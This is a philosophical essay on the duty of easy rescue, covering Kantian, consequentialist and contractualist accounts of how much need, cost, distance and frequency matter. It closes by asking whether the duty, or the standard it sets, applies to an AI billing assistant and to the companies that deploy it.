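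Hope, in *Perfect and Imperfect Duty*, objects that a duty never to be indifferent cannot be a perfect duty. We can fulfil a perfect duty towards everybody at once, as we do by murdering no one, but we cannot avoid being indifferent to most people in the world. He adds that Kant regards a world of universal indifference as conceivable, which makes the duty against indifference imperfect. The first point seems to miss Stohr's meaning. She defines indifference as an attitude, and Formosa and Sticker point out that we can regard everyone's permissible ends as valuable even though we can act for only a few people. The second point is correct but matters less than Hope suggests, because Stohr needs her duty only to be strict, not to pass Kant's test for perfect duties.

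Stohr's account has a more serious problem. Suppose the driver feels terrible about the man in the fourth car, thinks hard about what he stands to lose, and drives on because she is exhausted. By Stohr's definition she is not indifferent, since she factored his ends into her plans. Stohr could reply that driving on *expresses* indifference whatever the driver feels, because she has no plausible excuse. But to know that exhaustion is no excuse, we must already have compared a few hours' tiredness with a man's life. Stohr's condition that the other person can reasonably expect help has a similar problem, since it is hard to say what people can reasonably expect without saying when one ought to help. She says that whether a refusal is indifferent depends on urgency, proximity, the burden of helping and whether others are likely to help. These are mostly facts about the situation, and someone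 could use them to decide whether the driver must stop without considering her attitude. "Indifferent" describes very well what is wrong with most people who would drive on, but it is less clear that it explains why they have to stop.

### Distress

Sticker argues that Kant's claim that no one can rationally will a world without help is plausible only because people can fall into distress. Someone could well prefer a world in which nobody helped with trivial things, since she might otherwise spend so much time on other people's errands that she never got to her own projects. But she cannot rationally will that nobody help her when her life, or everything else she cares about, is at stake. Sticker shows that Kant mentions distress nearly every time he argues for the duty, even in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where the duty extends to all of other people's permissible ends. He therefore calls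 distress a "constitutive concern" of beneficence, meaning that beings like us would have no such duty without it.

He then assumes that the concerns that ground a duty must also guide how we apply it. For example, a town that sets up a fire brigade because houses burn down may also want it to rescue cats from trees, but a crew that keeps working on a cat while a house burns has misunderstood what the brigade is for. Sticker finds some support for his assumption in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where Kant says he will discuss how to apply moral laws and then argues very briefly for several duties. One of these arguments is that nobody could consent to belong to a world whose members all met other people's distress "with complete indifference". Kant puts this duty to help beside the prohibitions on deceit and suicide and does not suggest that it is any less strict.

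This helps with Kant's remark that a failure of beneficence is mere lack of virtue unless the person makes it her principle not to comply. The man who lets the child drown so that he can carry his friend's piano has not decided never to help people. But he gives no weight to what makes helping a duty, and Sticker concludes that he acts on a principle incompatible with beneficence, which makes him guilty of vice. If he still helps his friends, he probably does it because he likes them.

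Distress can be outweighed, however, and it gives the person in distress no right to be rescued. Sticker compares what each option puts at risk. The violinist can practise tomorrow, when it will be too late to save the child. If a rescue threatened to destroy her ability to develop her talents at all, for instance by killing her, something equally fundamental would be at stake for her. In principle a long series of rescues could have this effect too, and someone who feared that her capacities would decline might take time off from charity work.

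Sticker asks an agent who says he has helped before to imagine that he is the one drowning. He would not accept the bystander's past rescues as an excuse, so he cannot will a maxim that contains this exception. On this reasoning, the driver's past help rightly doesn't count, and she has to stop at the fourth car. But a drowning person would reject almost any excuse, including that the passer-by was protecting her talents, which Sticker thinks can be a good reason to take a break. To allow for that reason, Sticker has to let the agent judge the maxim from the rescuer's position as well as the victim's. The driver can then ask for her hunger and tiredness to be considered too. We should still reject her excuse, but only because a meal and a rest matter so much less than a life.

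### A record of helping

In their joint paper, published in the same year, Formosa and Sticker give a different answer. They aim to show that what Kant asks of us overall is moderate. They begin by observing that the argument against never helping proves very little. If everybody adopted the maxim of helping others once in their lives, people in distress would still have some hope of help, so willing this seems to involve no contradiction. (Readers who see a contradiction may raise the amount until it disappears, say to once a month.) Treating humanity as an end requires more, because it obliges us to make other people's ends our own. We must give weight to everybody's permissible ends when we deliberate, and we must do something for some people on some occasions.

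Our own ends count as well. Kant argues that a law of benevolence towards everyone has to include the person who makes it, since everybody except me is not everybody, and he adds that in benevolence "I am closest to myself" (6:451). Formosa and Sticker infer, unlike both the rigorists and Hill, that we may give our own projects priority without making any exception to the duty. But we act wrongly if we become indifferent to others. As long as we are not indifferent, we are more virtuous the more we help, but we do no wrong by helping less.

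The tired driver is well above the line. Formosa and Sticker accept that someone who regularly makes real sacrifices for others, and who takes a drowning child's ends seriously but still walks past, may not be indifferent, and then she may have done nothing wrong. So on their account the driver may be permitted to pass the fourth car. They admit that readers may see this as a drawback, but think it is worth accepting for a theory that does not ask too much of us in a world full of emergencies. To make it easier to accept, they say we should hesitate to judge people on one omission, because the passer-by could be a committed humanitarian enjoying her first day off in years. They add that a man who saves a child on Monday but refuses on Tuesday because he got his clothes wet the day before is at least close to indifference, and owes us an explanation. And Kant, they say, would remind us that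 people who throw others into ponds, or profit from their being there, are much worse than people who fail to pull them out.

The example of the humanitarian gives us a reason not to call her vicious, but no reason to think she was permitted to leave the child. Formosa and Sticker cannot easily separate these judgements, because on their account a failure to help is wrong only when it shows indifference. Their verdict also fits badly with Sticker's own paper, which denies that past rescues excuse us from an easy rescue now. He does say that we must help if we "occasionally" meet someone in acute peril, so he could treat constant emergencies differently. That might be right for Portmore's hundreds of ponds, but two children in two days, or four cars in one day, are hardly enough to make a difference. On these cases, Sticker's own paper is more persuasive than the joint one.

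### Two duties, or one that changes

Violetta Igneski avoids the problem of the driver's record. In her dissertation, *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001), she defends a perfect duty to rescue alongside an imperfect duty to help the needy. Herman's 1984 essay also has two duties, but Igneski distinguishes hers by what they require. The duty to rescue requires a particular act, and performing it fully discharges the duty. The duty to help the needy requires us to adopt an end, and although we can do our share, we never finish. Igneski does not claim that either duty is necessarily stronger than the other.

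On this view the fourth car is no special problem. Just as someone who has repaid three lenders still owes money to the fourth, a driver who has rescued three people still has a duty to rescue the fourth. None of the other accounts explains this so simply. But a Kantian will ask where the perfect duty comes from. A world in which nobody rescues anybody may be terrible, but it is conceivable, and Formosa and Sticker doubt that a Kantian could show rescue to be a perfect duty. They add that a separate duty of rescue would not help if it were imperfect, since we would still have to explain why earlier rescues do not count towards it. Philosophers who do not derive duties as Kant does can avoid this difficulty, but they need another argument for the duty.

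Cummiskey keeps a single duty and makes it much more demanding. As Stohr reports, he argues in *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996) that we must act beneficently whenever this does not conflict with some other duty, and that particular acts of beneficence can be perfect duties. The driver must then stop at the fourth car, and at a fifth, but it also seems that she should not have been going to the theatre. Hill thinks a person who has given a reasonable amount of time to charity may turn down a further request to practise the clarinet, play with her dog or read a novel. Cummiskey thinks this sets the standard too low. His view explains why the driver must stop, but it makes the night of the crash much less different from other nights than most people suppose, and that difference is what we wanted to explain.

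Hope names Cummiskey among the philosophers who believe that an imperfect duty can become perfect in certain circumstances. Hope argues that this is impossible on Kant's definitions. Whether a duty is perfect depends only on how the maxim it rules out fails Kant's test, and the maxim of never helping anyone remains conceivable even when a man is bleeding at the side of the road.

Hope also notes that "perfect" has had other meanings. Early modern writers on natural law called a duty perfect if human society could not do without it, and modern liberals often use the word for duties that are important, precise and strictly binding. The driver's duty to stop is certainly perfect in the liberal sense. Igneski calls rescue perfect because it demands a particular act, and she is right in that sense too. Part of this dispute is therefore about words, but whether the injured man has a *right* to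 be rescued is a real question that calling the duty perfect cannot settle.

Hope's own proposal relies on a distinction Kant draws in the *Metaphysics of Morals* between duties and obligations. A duty is a general principle, and an obligation is what the principle requires in a particular situation. An imperfect duty is "nonessential" in the sense that we can pass up some opportunities to act on it and still live as morality demands. But an obligation under it may be essential. Hope's example is someone who sees a person collapse and could easily save him by calling 999, but chooses not to. The duty to help is still imperfect, but the obligation to make the call is as strict as any. Hill had made the related point against Cummiskey that "imperfect" describes general principles, so an act can fall under an imperfect duty without being optional.

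This seems the best way to make sense of the claim that an imperfect duty can "become" perfect. The duty does not change, but it gives rise to an obligation that leaves no choice about when to help. But we still need to know which obligations are essential. Hope borrows his answer from Marcia Baron, who thinks that some failures to help are so bad that we could not seriously describe the person as committed to helping. This is very close to Hill's test, and the driver who has stopped three times passes it. Hope could still reach the right verdict by relying on his assumption that nobody may say "I've done enough for now" without pointing to some other moral demand. However, that is the rigorist position, which makes ordinary evenings at the theatre hard to justify. The case of the fourth car therefore suggests that Hope can't set aside the dispute between Hill and the rigorists, as he believes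 he can.

He could do so by letting the strictness of an obligation depend on what is at stake each time. The driver would compare the man's life with her own supper and rest, and would have to stop, just as she did for the first car. Her earlier rescues would then matter only if they had made this one more burdensome or less useful, for example if she were too exhausted to pull over safely.

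## How great must the need be, and how small the cost?

The tired driver needs no exact measure to see that the man's life matters more than her supper. She would need one if she had to wreck her own car to reach him, or if he were about to lose a finger rather than his life. Herman tells us which needs count as true needs, but she gives a helper's lost interests no weight, so her account treats a missed play and a wrecked car alike. Philosophers outside the Kantian tradition usually state the duty as a principle with two thresholds: how bad the harm must be, and how much the rescuer must be ready to lose to prevent it.

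### Singer's two principles

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), written while nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care, offers two versions of a principle about preventing bad things. On the strong version, we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without "sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". A sacrifice is comparable if we would have to cause something equally bad, do something wrong in itself, or give up an equally significant good. On the moderate version, which later writers often call the weak one, we ought to prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer thinks the strong version is correct, and uses the moderate one to show how much follows even from a principle he calls "surely undeniable".

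The strong and moderate principles both require a passer-by to wade into the pond, because muddy clothes have no moral significance. They give different answers when the rescuer would lose more. Bauhn (2011), in *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue*, quotes a case from Jonathan Quong in which someone can save a drowning child only by becoming paraplegic. If death is so much worse than paralysis that the two are not comparable, the strong principle requires the rescue, though Quong expects many people to disagree that it is required. The moderate principle does not require it, since losing the use of one's legs is plainly significant. But the moderate principle also fails to cover some easy rescues. Stohr's parent will miss her daughter's first violin concert if she stops for the injured man, which is a morally significant loss. Because the principle applies only when the rescuer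 would lose nothing significant, it neither requires her to stop nor excuses her from stopping.

The two versions also differ in how serious the need must be. The strong one applies to anything bad, however minor. Under it, Fred ought to hold the lift doors, because ten seconds of his time matters less than the wait he would spare the others. The moderate one doesn't apply to a need this minor.

Distance makes no difference on either version, and neither does the number of other people who could help. Singer admits that we may be better at judging what a nearby person needs, but he thinks relief organisations have removed most of that advantage. He also argues that although the Bengal Relief Fund would have enough if everyone gave £5, this doesn't limit anyone's duty to £5, because not everyone is giving that much. He infers that it is wrong to buy new clothes just to look well dressed when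 the money could keep somebody from starving. On the strong version, we should go on giving until a further gift would cause us as much suffering as it relieved.

In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, the political theorist David Miller objects that this reasoning fails even in the pond case. He imagines a man hurrying to catch the weekly plane to Africa, where a famine relief operation will stall without him. If the man must still stop to save a drowning child, the duty of rescue cannot be a duty to prevent as much harm as possible. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, could accept that he should catch the plane, or could recommend a general rule of saving the person in front of us, since we can usually be surer of that rescue. Miller rejects both answers because he thinks the duty holds even when passing by would certainly prevent more deaths.

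Bauhn discusses a similar case, in which stopping to rescue a child means failing to post money in time to save ten starving people. He thinks the child comes first because somebody else could still send the money, while nobody else can reach the child. But if the ten also depended on this one person, Bauhn would save the ten. His view is easier to accept than Miller's. We find examples like these persuasive partly because we suspect that the distant rescue will go ahead anyway. If an example rules that out, the fact that one person is nearby is not a good enough reason to let ten others die.

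### How much more than a trivial cost?

T. M. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), can require larger sacrifices than muddy clothes. Scanlon, a contractualist, holds that an act is wrong if nobody could reasonably reject the principles that forbid it. As Miller quotes the Rescue Principle, it is wrong not to prevent "something very bad" or relieve another person's "dire plight" when doing so would take only a "slight (or even moderate) sacrifice". A missed concert is a moderate sacrifice at most, so the parent has to stop. Paralysis is far more than moderate, so the principle doesn't require it. These verdicts are closer to common opinion than the verdicts of either of Singer's versions, but they depend on what counts as "moderate", and a loss that is moderate for one person could ruin another.

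Writers on medical ethics usually set the limit lower, at a minimal cost to the rescuer. They have used the duty to rescue to argue, for instance, that researchers must tell participants about urgent medical findings and that people should become organ donors. Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, agree that easy rescue is a duty but point out that the duty may extend beyond minimal costs. Suppose a man can save a child caught on a railway line only by pushing his expensive sports car into the path of the train. Many people think he must. Psychiatrists also have a duty to warn people their patients threaten, although breaking confidentiality can expose them to legal trouble.

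Rulli and Millum trace the low limit to a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which confines the duty to acts without "very significant risks, costs, or burdens" for the rescuer. That wording allows a higher limit than they suggest, because a cost can be well above minimal without being very significant. The limit matters in a case where malaria researchers in Mali discover that a participant has a severe heart defect, unrelated to their study, that nobody in the country can treat. They could fly her to their own country for surgery. If the duty covers only minimal costs, they need not do this, but if it can require a man to sacrifice his sports car, perhaps they must.

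Rulli and Millum say that a researcher who is not wealthy would deserve praise for paying but has no obligation to pay. They don't compare him directly with the owner of the expensive sports car, whose loss might be just as large in dollars. The difference is that the car's owner can probably afford the loss. So it seems better to measure a cost by its effect on the rescuer's life than by its price.

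Bauhn offers the most exact limit of this kind. He starts from Alan Gewirth's principle that we must prevent "basic harms" to others when we can do so at "no comparable cost" to ourselves. Basic well-being includes life and the general abilities that any agent needs, such as seeing, hearing, moving and concentrating. Nobody has to accept the total and permanent loss of any of these to save a stranger, but a rescuer may have to accept a limited and temporary loss. An opera singer must save a drowning man even if she catches a cold and cannot perform for a while. When it is unclear whether a loss counts as temporary, as with a headache that lasts a year, Bauhn leaves the decision to the rescuer.

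This rules out Quong's paralysis and includes the parent's concert. But money doesn't fit easily into a scheme about abilities. The man who loses his sports car can still see, walk and think, but so could someone who had given away most of her savings. Bauhn's limit may therefore permit much larger financial demands than he seems to have in mind.

Bauhn also says that nobody has to risk her life for a stranger, but stopping beside a busy road always carries some risk of death. The size of the risk must therefore matter, along with the chance of success. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine describes a passer-by who would have a one in five chance of surviving turbulent water and a one in ten chance of saving the child. He has a good excuse for not trying, but someone who faced a one in a million chance of dying and was almost sure to save the child would not. Philosophers have no accepted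 figure for how much risk is too much between these extremes. Barry and Øverland write that there is "little agreement about just how much cost" an innocent bystander must bear, and Miller declines to set an upper limit, beyond saying that the cost must be significantly less than the harm to the victim.

Pummer (2023) argues in *The Rules of Rescue* that it is often wrong to give less help rather than more, even when the sacrifice involved makes it permissible not to help at all. Suppose a woman would lose a hand if she entered a burning building to rescue two children. She may stay outside, but if she goes in and can carry out both children as easily as one, she may not leave the second behind. She would lose the hand whether she saved one child or both, so the injury is no reason to save only one.

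One reviewer of *The Rules of Rescue* remarks that readers might expect Pummer to defend either demanding requirements or extensive freedom, but he defends both. The awkward result is that it would be wrong for the woman to save one child but not wrong to save nobody, yet nobody would want her to stay outside for that reason. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews cautions that Pummer's explanations have limited value for people who don't share his intuitions about stylised examples. Most people probably do share them in this example, at least.

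### Does the rescuer have to be there?

None of these principles limits how far away the victim can be. Miller thinks distance matters because rescue is a duty of justice that arises from a direct physical encounter. He means that the victim has a right to be rescued and that others may enforce the duty. For example, if a strong swimmer on the beach ignores a drowning bather, a non-swimmer may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea. In a 2012 Econlib post replying to Singer, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that an act can be obligatory without being enforceable, and doubts that one may point a gun at someone who refuses to save a child. The two examples are compatible, since threatening someone's camera is much milder than threatening their life.

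If Miller is right, the unconscious man in the car may have a right to the driver's help, an explanation that Hope's example of three men on the rocks seemed to rule out. Miller agrees that the rescuer doesn't wrong the man she leaves behind. But he thinks each victim has a right to be rescued, which fails to produce an obligation only because the rescuer is already meeting her obligation to somebody else. On his view, she would have wronged them all if she had stayed on the shore.

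It still isn't obvious why the right should hold against her in particular. Miller accepts that distance has no moral importance of its own, and looks for features that usually accompany closeness. A victim is often uniquely vulnerable to someone nearby, who may be the only person able to notice the danger and act in time. People who are close also tend to exchange looks or words, and it would be appalling to turn away after that because helping was inconvenient. Finally, we claim authority over the space around our bodies, and Miller thinks we should accept some responsibility for what happens there. This last idea is the least convincing, because a rescuer may have to swim a hundred yards, far beyond anybody's personal space. Miller replies that the space can stretch, as it does when someone objects to a stalker who only stays within sight.

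Miller treats remote rescues as exceptional. He imagines a drone operator who sees someone in peril through a camera and has the only drone in the area. The victim is uniquely vulnerable to the operator, although they may be miles apart. Miller allows that vulnerability or encounter at a distance might be enough to create a duty, and that we might interpret the duty more widely if such cases became common. He is less sure about meetings over the internet, which he suggests may not have the same moral significance as meeting face to face.

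Suppose a human clerk at the subscription service read the message about the overdose. The customer has written to the clerk, who may be the only other person who knows, and the two can keep talking. The clerk therefore satisfies Miller's conditions about as well as the drone operator does, even if the customer lives in another country. If Miller accepts that the operator has a duty, he has little reason to deny that the clerk has one too.

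Valentini, in *Social Samaritan Justice*, asks why this particular rescuer should owe help to this particular victim. It isn't enough that the rescuer could help at reasonable cost, because she could also help hundreds of other people by making small donations. Being in a *unique* position to help would explain her duty only if no other bystander could help. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Glenda Moore's car got stuck on Staten Island and the current swept away her two sons, aged two and four. She knocked on several doors, and nobody helped. No householder was in a unique position, so on that view none of them owed her help. Valentini concludes that needy people have a right to such help from fellow members of their political community, while helping outsiders is a matter of beneficence. Miller objects that we have just as strong an obligation to rescue a stranger while travelling abroad.

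His own answer is that several bystanders hold the duty together and have to divide it fairly. Suppose five people are drowning and five bystanders could each save one, but four of the bystanders walk away. The remaining rescuer has a duty of justice to save only one person, although she may then have a humanitarian duty to save the rest, which others normally may not enforce. Bauhn goes further. He thinks that if nobody else will act, her help has become necessary, and the limit on her duty is "the cost to yourself, not the fairness of your share". Singer thinks the idle bystanders make no difference to her duty. These philosophers would all tell her to keep going if she can do so with little sacrifice. They disagree about whether the people left in the water could complain about her as well as about the four who walked away.

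Rulli and Millum doubt that closeness can limit the duty as its defenders want. They observe that people in Calcutta walk past beggars and malnourished children who are both near and easy to identify, and that most regard giving to them as charity. They are equally sceptical of the "rule of rescue", the tendency to favour identifiable victims at great expense. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died in 1987 after Oregon's Medicaid programme refused to pay for a bone-marrow transplant, and public outrage helped bring about reform of the state's health plan. Rulli and Millum think such outrage reflects how vivid a person's need is to us, and that vividness is no moral reason to put that person first. This counts against a duty that depends on identifiability alone, but it is less of a problem for Miller, who can say that a beggar in a crowded city isn't uniquely vulnerable to any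 one passer-by.

### From an accident to a famine

Schmidtz, in *Islands in a Sea of Obligation* (2000), tests the importance of distance with two otherwise similar cases. In ACCIDENT, you come across a crash and can save one victim by stopping, which will cost you a hundred dollars. In FAMINE, a letter asks you for a hundred dollars, and one person will live if and only if you send it. Schmidtz assumes for the sake of argument that you have a duty in ACCIDENT, and asks what might prevent the conclusion that you have one in FAMINE too.

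He considers three kinds of obstacles. We may be uncertain whether intervening will do the beneficiaries more harm than good. We accept some duties because they make life meaningful, and we must reject others for the same reason. Institutions also help determine what we ought to expect from one another.

The uncertainty cannot separate the cases as he describes them, because in both the hundred dollars is certain to save a life. It does apply to real appeals, which carry no such guarantee. Bauhn adds that we can rarely show that particular people will die unless a particular donor gives. The concern about a meaningful life is weak when there is only one letter, since losing a hundred dollars leaves most people's plans intact. It becomes serious if the same reasoning obliges us to answer every letter. This obstacle therefore depends on how often one has to help, and Miller relies on the same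 point when he defends limiting the duty to physical encounters. We seldom find ourselves next to someone in mortal danger, so a duty restricted to those occasions takes away little of our freedom.

Institutions affect who pays for a rescue and what help we may expect. According to Rulli and Millum, taxpayers share the cost of a fire brigade, and a community could compensate the man who sacrifices his sports car. An institution also has a better reason than an individual to refuse an expensive rescue, because it owes help to its other members and must treat them fairly. That might justify Oregon's refusal to fund Coby Howard's transplant, even though his doctor was right to ask for it. Professionals owe more than passers-by, but only within their roles. Firefighters have to risk their lives but not their own savings, while doctors may have to give time and resources but seldom risk their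 lives. A lifeguard owes swimmers more than the rest of us do, but has no extra duty to people in burning buildings.

Rulli and Millum also argue that missing or badly run institutions are a large part of why so many people need rescue, a point that resembles Herman's about the surgeon's endless queue. *Collectivizing Rescue Obligations in Bioethics* makes a related criticism of the habit of treating rescues as random, unavoidable events whose context doesn't matter.

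### Fifty accidents

Suppose the driver comes upon fifty accidents like the one in ACCIDENT. Each has one victim whom only she can save, and each rescue costs her $100, so saving everyone costs $5,000. Suppose also that the most anyone has to pay to save a stranger is $1,000. The figure is arbitrary, but some such limit follows from any view on which costs can excuse us.

If the limit applies to each rescue separately, she must stop all fifty times, because each rescue costs her $100, which is below the $1,000 limit. She would also have to stop at five hundred accidents, at a cost of $50,000. If the limit applies to her total losses, she reaches it after ten rescues and may drive past the other forty people. Her duty to each victim then depends on the order in which she meets them. She may let the eleventh victim die to save $100, although she would have had to pay up to $1,000 to rescue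 him if she had met him first.

Adding up only the costs is also unfair to the victims. The driver would pay $5,000 for fifty lives, which is still $100 a life. Singer's strong principle therefore supports saving all fifty on either way of counting, provided the losses don't harm the driver in a way comparable to a death. His moderate principle is ambiguous. For most people $100 is not morally significant and $5,000 is, so the principle requires each rescue considered separately but not all fifty together. Scanlon's "moderate sacrifice" has the same ambiguity. A defender of counting the total can reply that the benefits go to fifty different people, each of whom can ask for only $100, while one person bears all the costs. That is a good reason to care about the total, though it doesn't tell us what the limit should be.

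It is better to ask how losing another $100 would affect the driver, given what she has already lost. If she began with $10,000 in savings, she still has more than $5,000 before the last rescue, and paying for it is no great hardship. If she began with $2,500, twenty rescues leave her with $500, and the next $100 may have to come out of her rent money. As at the fourth car, her earlier rescues matter only because they reduced what she has left.

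The method also explains why the time between accidents matters. Fifty accidents in fifty years cost the driver $100 a year, which most people with savings would hardly notice. A lifetime limit of $1,000 would nevertheless release her after ten years, so she could let the next victim die because of money she had spent over the previous decade. Fifty accidents in a month would be much harder to bear. Any limit on the total should therefore apply over a short period, long enough for the losses to add up but not long enough for her to recover from them.

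The method may still require too much of a wealthy driver. Caplan imagines a new drowning child every day and thinks a policy of rescuing them all would clearly go beyond duty. At $100 a day, that policy costs $36,500 a year. Many people would agree that she need not keep it up forever, but that doesn't mean she may rescue nobody. Portmore's view of the hundreds of ponds, that one must save enough of the children, seems closer to the truth. Pummer's argument also limits how she may use what she gives. If she is willing to lose $1,000, she may not spend it all on saving one person when it could save ten.

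When rescues are this frequent, Miller would give the job to paid professionals. A thousand local residents could pay for the fifty rescues by contributing $5 each. That would be the right arrangement for the road, but it won't help tonight's victim if nobody has set it up.

All these figures are for victims who will certainly die without help. Suppose instead that only one car in fifty holds anyone in danger, and the driver can't tell which until she stops. Each stop still costs her $100, but she now has to make fifty stops to save one person, which raises the cost of saving a life to $5,000. A limit on the cost of each stop would be the same in both cases, so a reasonable rule must also consider how likely it is that someone needs help, including when an assistant may be responding to a false alarm.

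The disputes in this section turn on seven variables:

| Variable | What it asks | Where it matters | Where it matters less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | How bad is the harm without help? | Scanlon and Singer's moderate version require something very bad; Bauhn requires a basic harm; Herman requires a true need | Singer's strong version covers any harm that outweighs the cost |
| Imminence | How soon will the harm come? | Miller confines rescue in the strict sense to imminent danger | Singer's principles do not mention it |
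| Probability | How likely is the harm, and how likely is help to work? | Rulli and Millum define rescue as averting near-certain harm; Schmidtz asks whether help might do more harm than good | Scanlon and Singer refer to what we can prevent, without saying how sure we must be |
| Cost | What does the rescuer lose? | Singer's strong version stops at a comparable loss, Scanlon's principle at a moderate one, and Bauhn's at a total and permanent loss of an ability | Herman (1984) counts only the helper's own true needs |
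| Who bears the cost | Does it fall on one person, a professional or an institution? | Rulli and Millum ask more of professionals and let institutions spread the cost; Bauhn asks more of parents and bodyguards | Singer still expects individuals to give when governments should |
| Whether others can help | Is this the only possible rescuer? | Miller divides the duty among bystanders; Bauhn puts parents and lifeguards first | Singer gives it no weight when the others do nothing |
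| Frequency | How often do such cases arise? | Caplan and Portmore relax the duty when rescues never end; Miller then calls for professionals | Herman (1984) rejects past help as an excuse |

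## Does the duty carry over to an AI assistant?

Someone can doubt that the billing assistant owes its user anything and still think that its reply to the message about the overdose should be as good as the one a duty of easy rescue would require from a person. Similarly, a smoke alarm has no duties, but one that stays silent during a fire is a bad alarm, and a company that knowingly sells such an alarm does wrong. Whether an assistant's conduct should meet the standard of a duty is therefore a separate question from whether the assistant can have that duty. The question about conduct matters more to the user, but to answer it we need to know who has to meet the standard, and why.

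### Who has the duty?

Writers on machine ethics use "artificial moral agent" in a strong sense and a weak one. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an agent in the strong sense has rights and responsibilities, while the weak sense borrows "agent" from software engineering and raises no questions of responsibility. In 2006 James Moor distinguished four kinds of machine agent. The first kind, such as a robot jockey, has ethical effects. The second, such as a safe autopilot, has ethical concerns built into its design. The third represents those concerns explicitly, as a program does when it estimates the utility of its options. Only the fourth, the "full ethical agent", makes ethical judgements and can reasonably justify them. The billing assistant could belong to the third kind if it can apply a rule about emergencies to a customer's message. It can also write out a justification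 for what it does, but people disagree about whether that amounts to having one.

In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) argues that AI systems cannot be agents in Kant's sense. A Kantian agent works out for herself what morality requires and is free to act on it, whereas an AI system's behavior depends on its programming, the objectives its makers chose and patterns in its training data. Sanwoolu compares AI systems to banking software that overpays a customer and to a sniffer dog that misses some drugs. Both mistakes may have serious consequences, but we blame neither the software nor the dog. By contrast, a grocer who has charged fair prices for so long that he no longer thinks about it still acts morally, because he can deliberate and govern himself.

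Someone who thinks AI systems could be agents can reply that Kant addressed the moral law to rational beings as such, so the lack of a body or feelings need not disqualify a machine. The comparison with the grocer also assumes the point in dispute, that AI systems are not beings that deliberate. These are fair points, but they don't make it useful to assign the duty to the billing assistant. Miller assumes that anyone who fails in a duty is open to sanctions such as blame and punishment. It is hard to see what blaming the assistant would achieve, or how the user would be better off if the duty belonged to the assistant and to nobody else.

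Many people would therefore hold the companies responsible. Lior, in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, thinks the question is whether the company knew that someone was in danger and did enough about it. Finding the responsible people inside a company can be difficult. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) point out in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* that accountability is spread among executives and system designers, and that most computer scientists admit they don't understand how AI systems make decisions. Probably nobody at the subscription business decided that the assistant should ignore an overdose.

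But a group can have a duty before its members have settled who will do what. Miller imagines three bystanders launching a rescue boat. Without discussing it, two take the oars and the third pushes off. The developer and the operator could divide the work just as naturally, with the developer training the model to respond to emergencies and the operator checking that its own instructions don't get in the way. If each leaves the work to the other, they jointly fail in their duty.

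A company can fail in this way even if nobody in it means any harm. Herman argues in her 2014 draft that due care, the duty to attend to whatever might foreseeably go wrong as we carry out our other duties, binds courts, corporations and battalions as well as individuals. To the objection that institutions have no minds and therefore no motives, she replies, "You don't need a psychology to have a motive in the relevant sense." An institution has a motive if certain values direct what it does. Her example is the US Supreme Court in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case. If the Court had refused to consider the psychologists Kenneth and Mamie Clark's findings on segregation and social disadvantage, it would arguably have been negligent, and its arguments would have been the evidence, whatever the individual judges privately wanted.

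On this view, the operator is at fault because it told the billing assistant to decline everything except payments and refunds, which kept the assistant's procedure from taking account of the most important fact in the customer's message. We can say this without finding an attitude in the assistant. A lucky outcome wouldn't clear the operator. Herman describes someone who promises to bring bread, forgets that the bakery closes at six, arrives at six-thirty and finds that it now stays open until seven. She keeps her promise but was still negligent. An operator that never considered emergencies would be negligent in the same way, even if its assistant happened to give this user good advice.

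Herman's argument is limited because due care has no content of its own and applies only where there is already another duty to carry out. The argument explains how a company can be at fault for its assistant's silence, but not why anyone has to rescue the user.

We could also judge the assistant's conduct directly, whoever bears the duty. According to Sanwoolu, Talbot and colleagues think we should not hold AI systems to duty-based standards, because these standards apply only to moral agents. Sanwoolu disagrees and thinks an AI system can follow Kant's test without being an agent. Her remark that we judge a program by how well it follows its specifications shows why we need a standard of this kind. By that measure, an assistant that politely ignores the overdose and returns the money has performed perfectly. If we think it has gone wrong, we must also be judging the specifications, which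 people wrote.

Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), illustrates how designers could supply the standard. In it, a simulated robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the river and drown unless the robot pulls them out. Until the robot learns to treat a person in the water as a reason for rescue, it carries on with its delivery. A "moral judge", such as a group of the system's stakeholders, then tells it that it had such a reason, and the software adds a rule linking a person in the water to an obligation to rescue. After that, the robot puts its delivery aside when someone falls in. The robot doesn't have to discover why drowning matters, because the judge already knows. But the judge has to be right, so the designers still need a good reason for the rule.

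### A rescuer that is never in distress

Kant's argument for a duty to help is hard to apply to an AI assistant. He argues that nobody can will a world without help, because anyone may one day be in serious trouble, but an assistant will never drown, starve or take an overdose. Sticker writes that if finite rational agents had no concern about their own distress, Kant could not establish that they have a duty of beneficence. Herman conceded in 1984 that beings who did not depend on one another might have no duty of mutual aid. Her later system of duties is no easier to extend to an assistant, since Ameriks describes its subjects as "finite, dependent, embodied" agents. *The Duty to Care*, which combines Kant with feminist care ethics, likewise derives a duty to meet people's fundamental needs from our "mutual and inevitable interdependence". A user's dependence on an assistant is not mutual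 in this way, because the assistant will never depend on the user for its life.

An AI assistant's lack of vulnerability is a particular problem for Sanwoolu's proposal. She recommends the version of Kant's principle that tells us to act only on maxims we can will as universal laws, partly because the other versions demand a rational will, which machines lack. This version rules out lying promises no matter who applies it, because such promises would fail if everyone made them. But it rules out a policy of never helping only because the person applying it wants to go on living. An assistant that applied the test to itself might correctly conclude that it is permitted to leave everyone in trouble.

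One reply is that assistants are dependent, since they need electricity, hardware and people to maintain both. Sticker remarks in a footnote that an agent with no ends would hardly count as an agent, and that Kant's principle might not apply to it. So if the assistant has no ends, the question of its own duty doesn't arise, and if it has some, it needs other people's services to achieve them. But an assistant with ends could consistently will a world in which people repair computers and nobody rescues anybody. To reach a duty of rescue, it would have to value its own survival and recognise that a person's need for an ambulance is the same kind of need as its own for power. It would be very odd to protect users by building a system to care about its own survival so that it had a Kantian reason to save other people.

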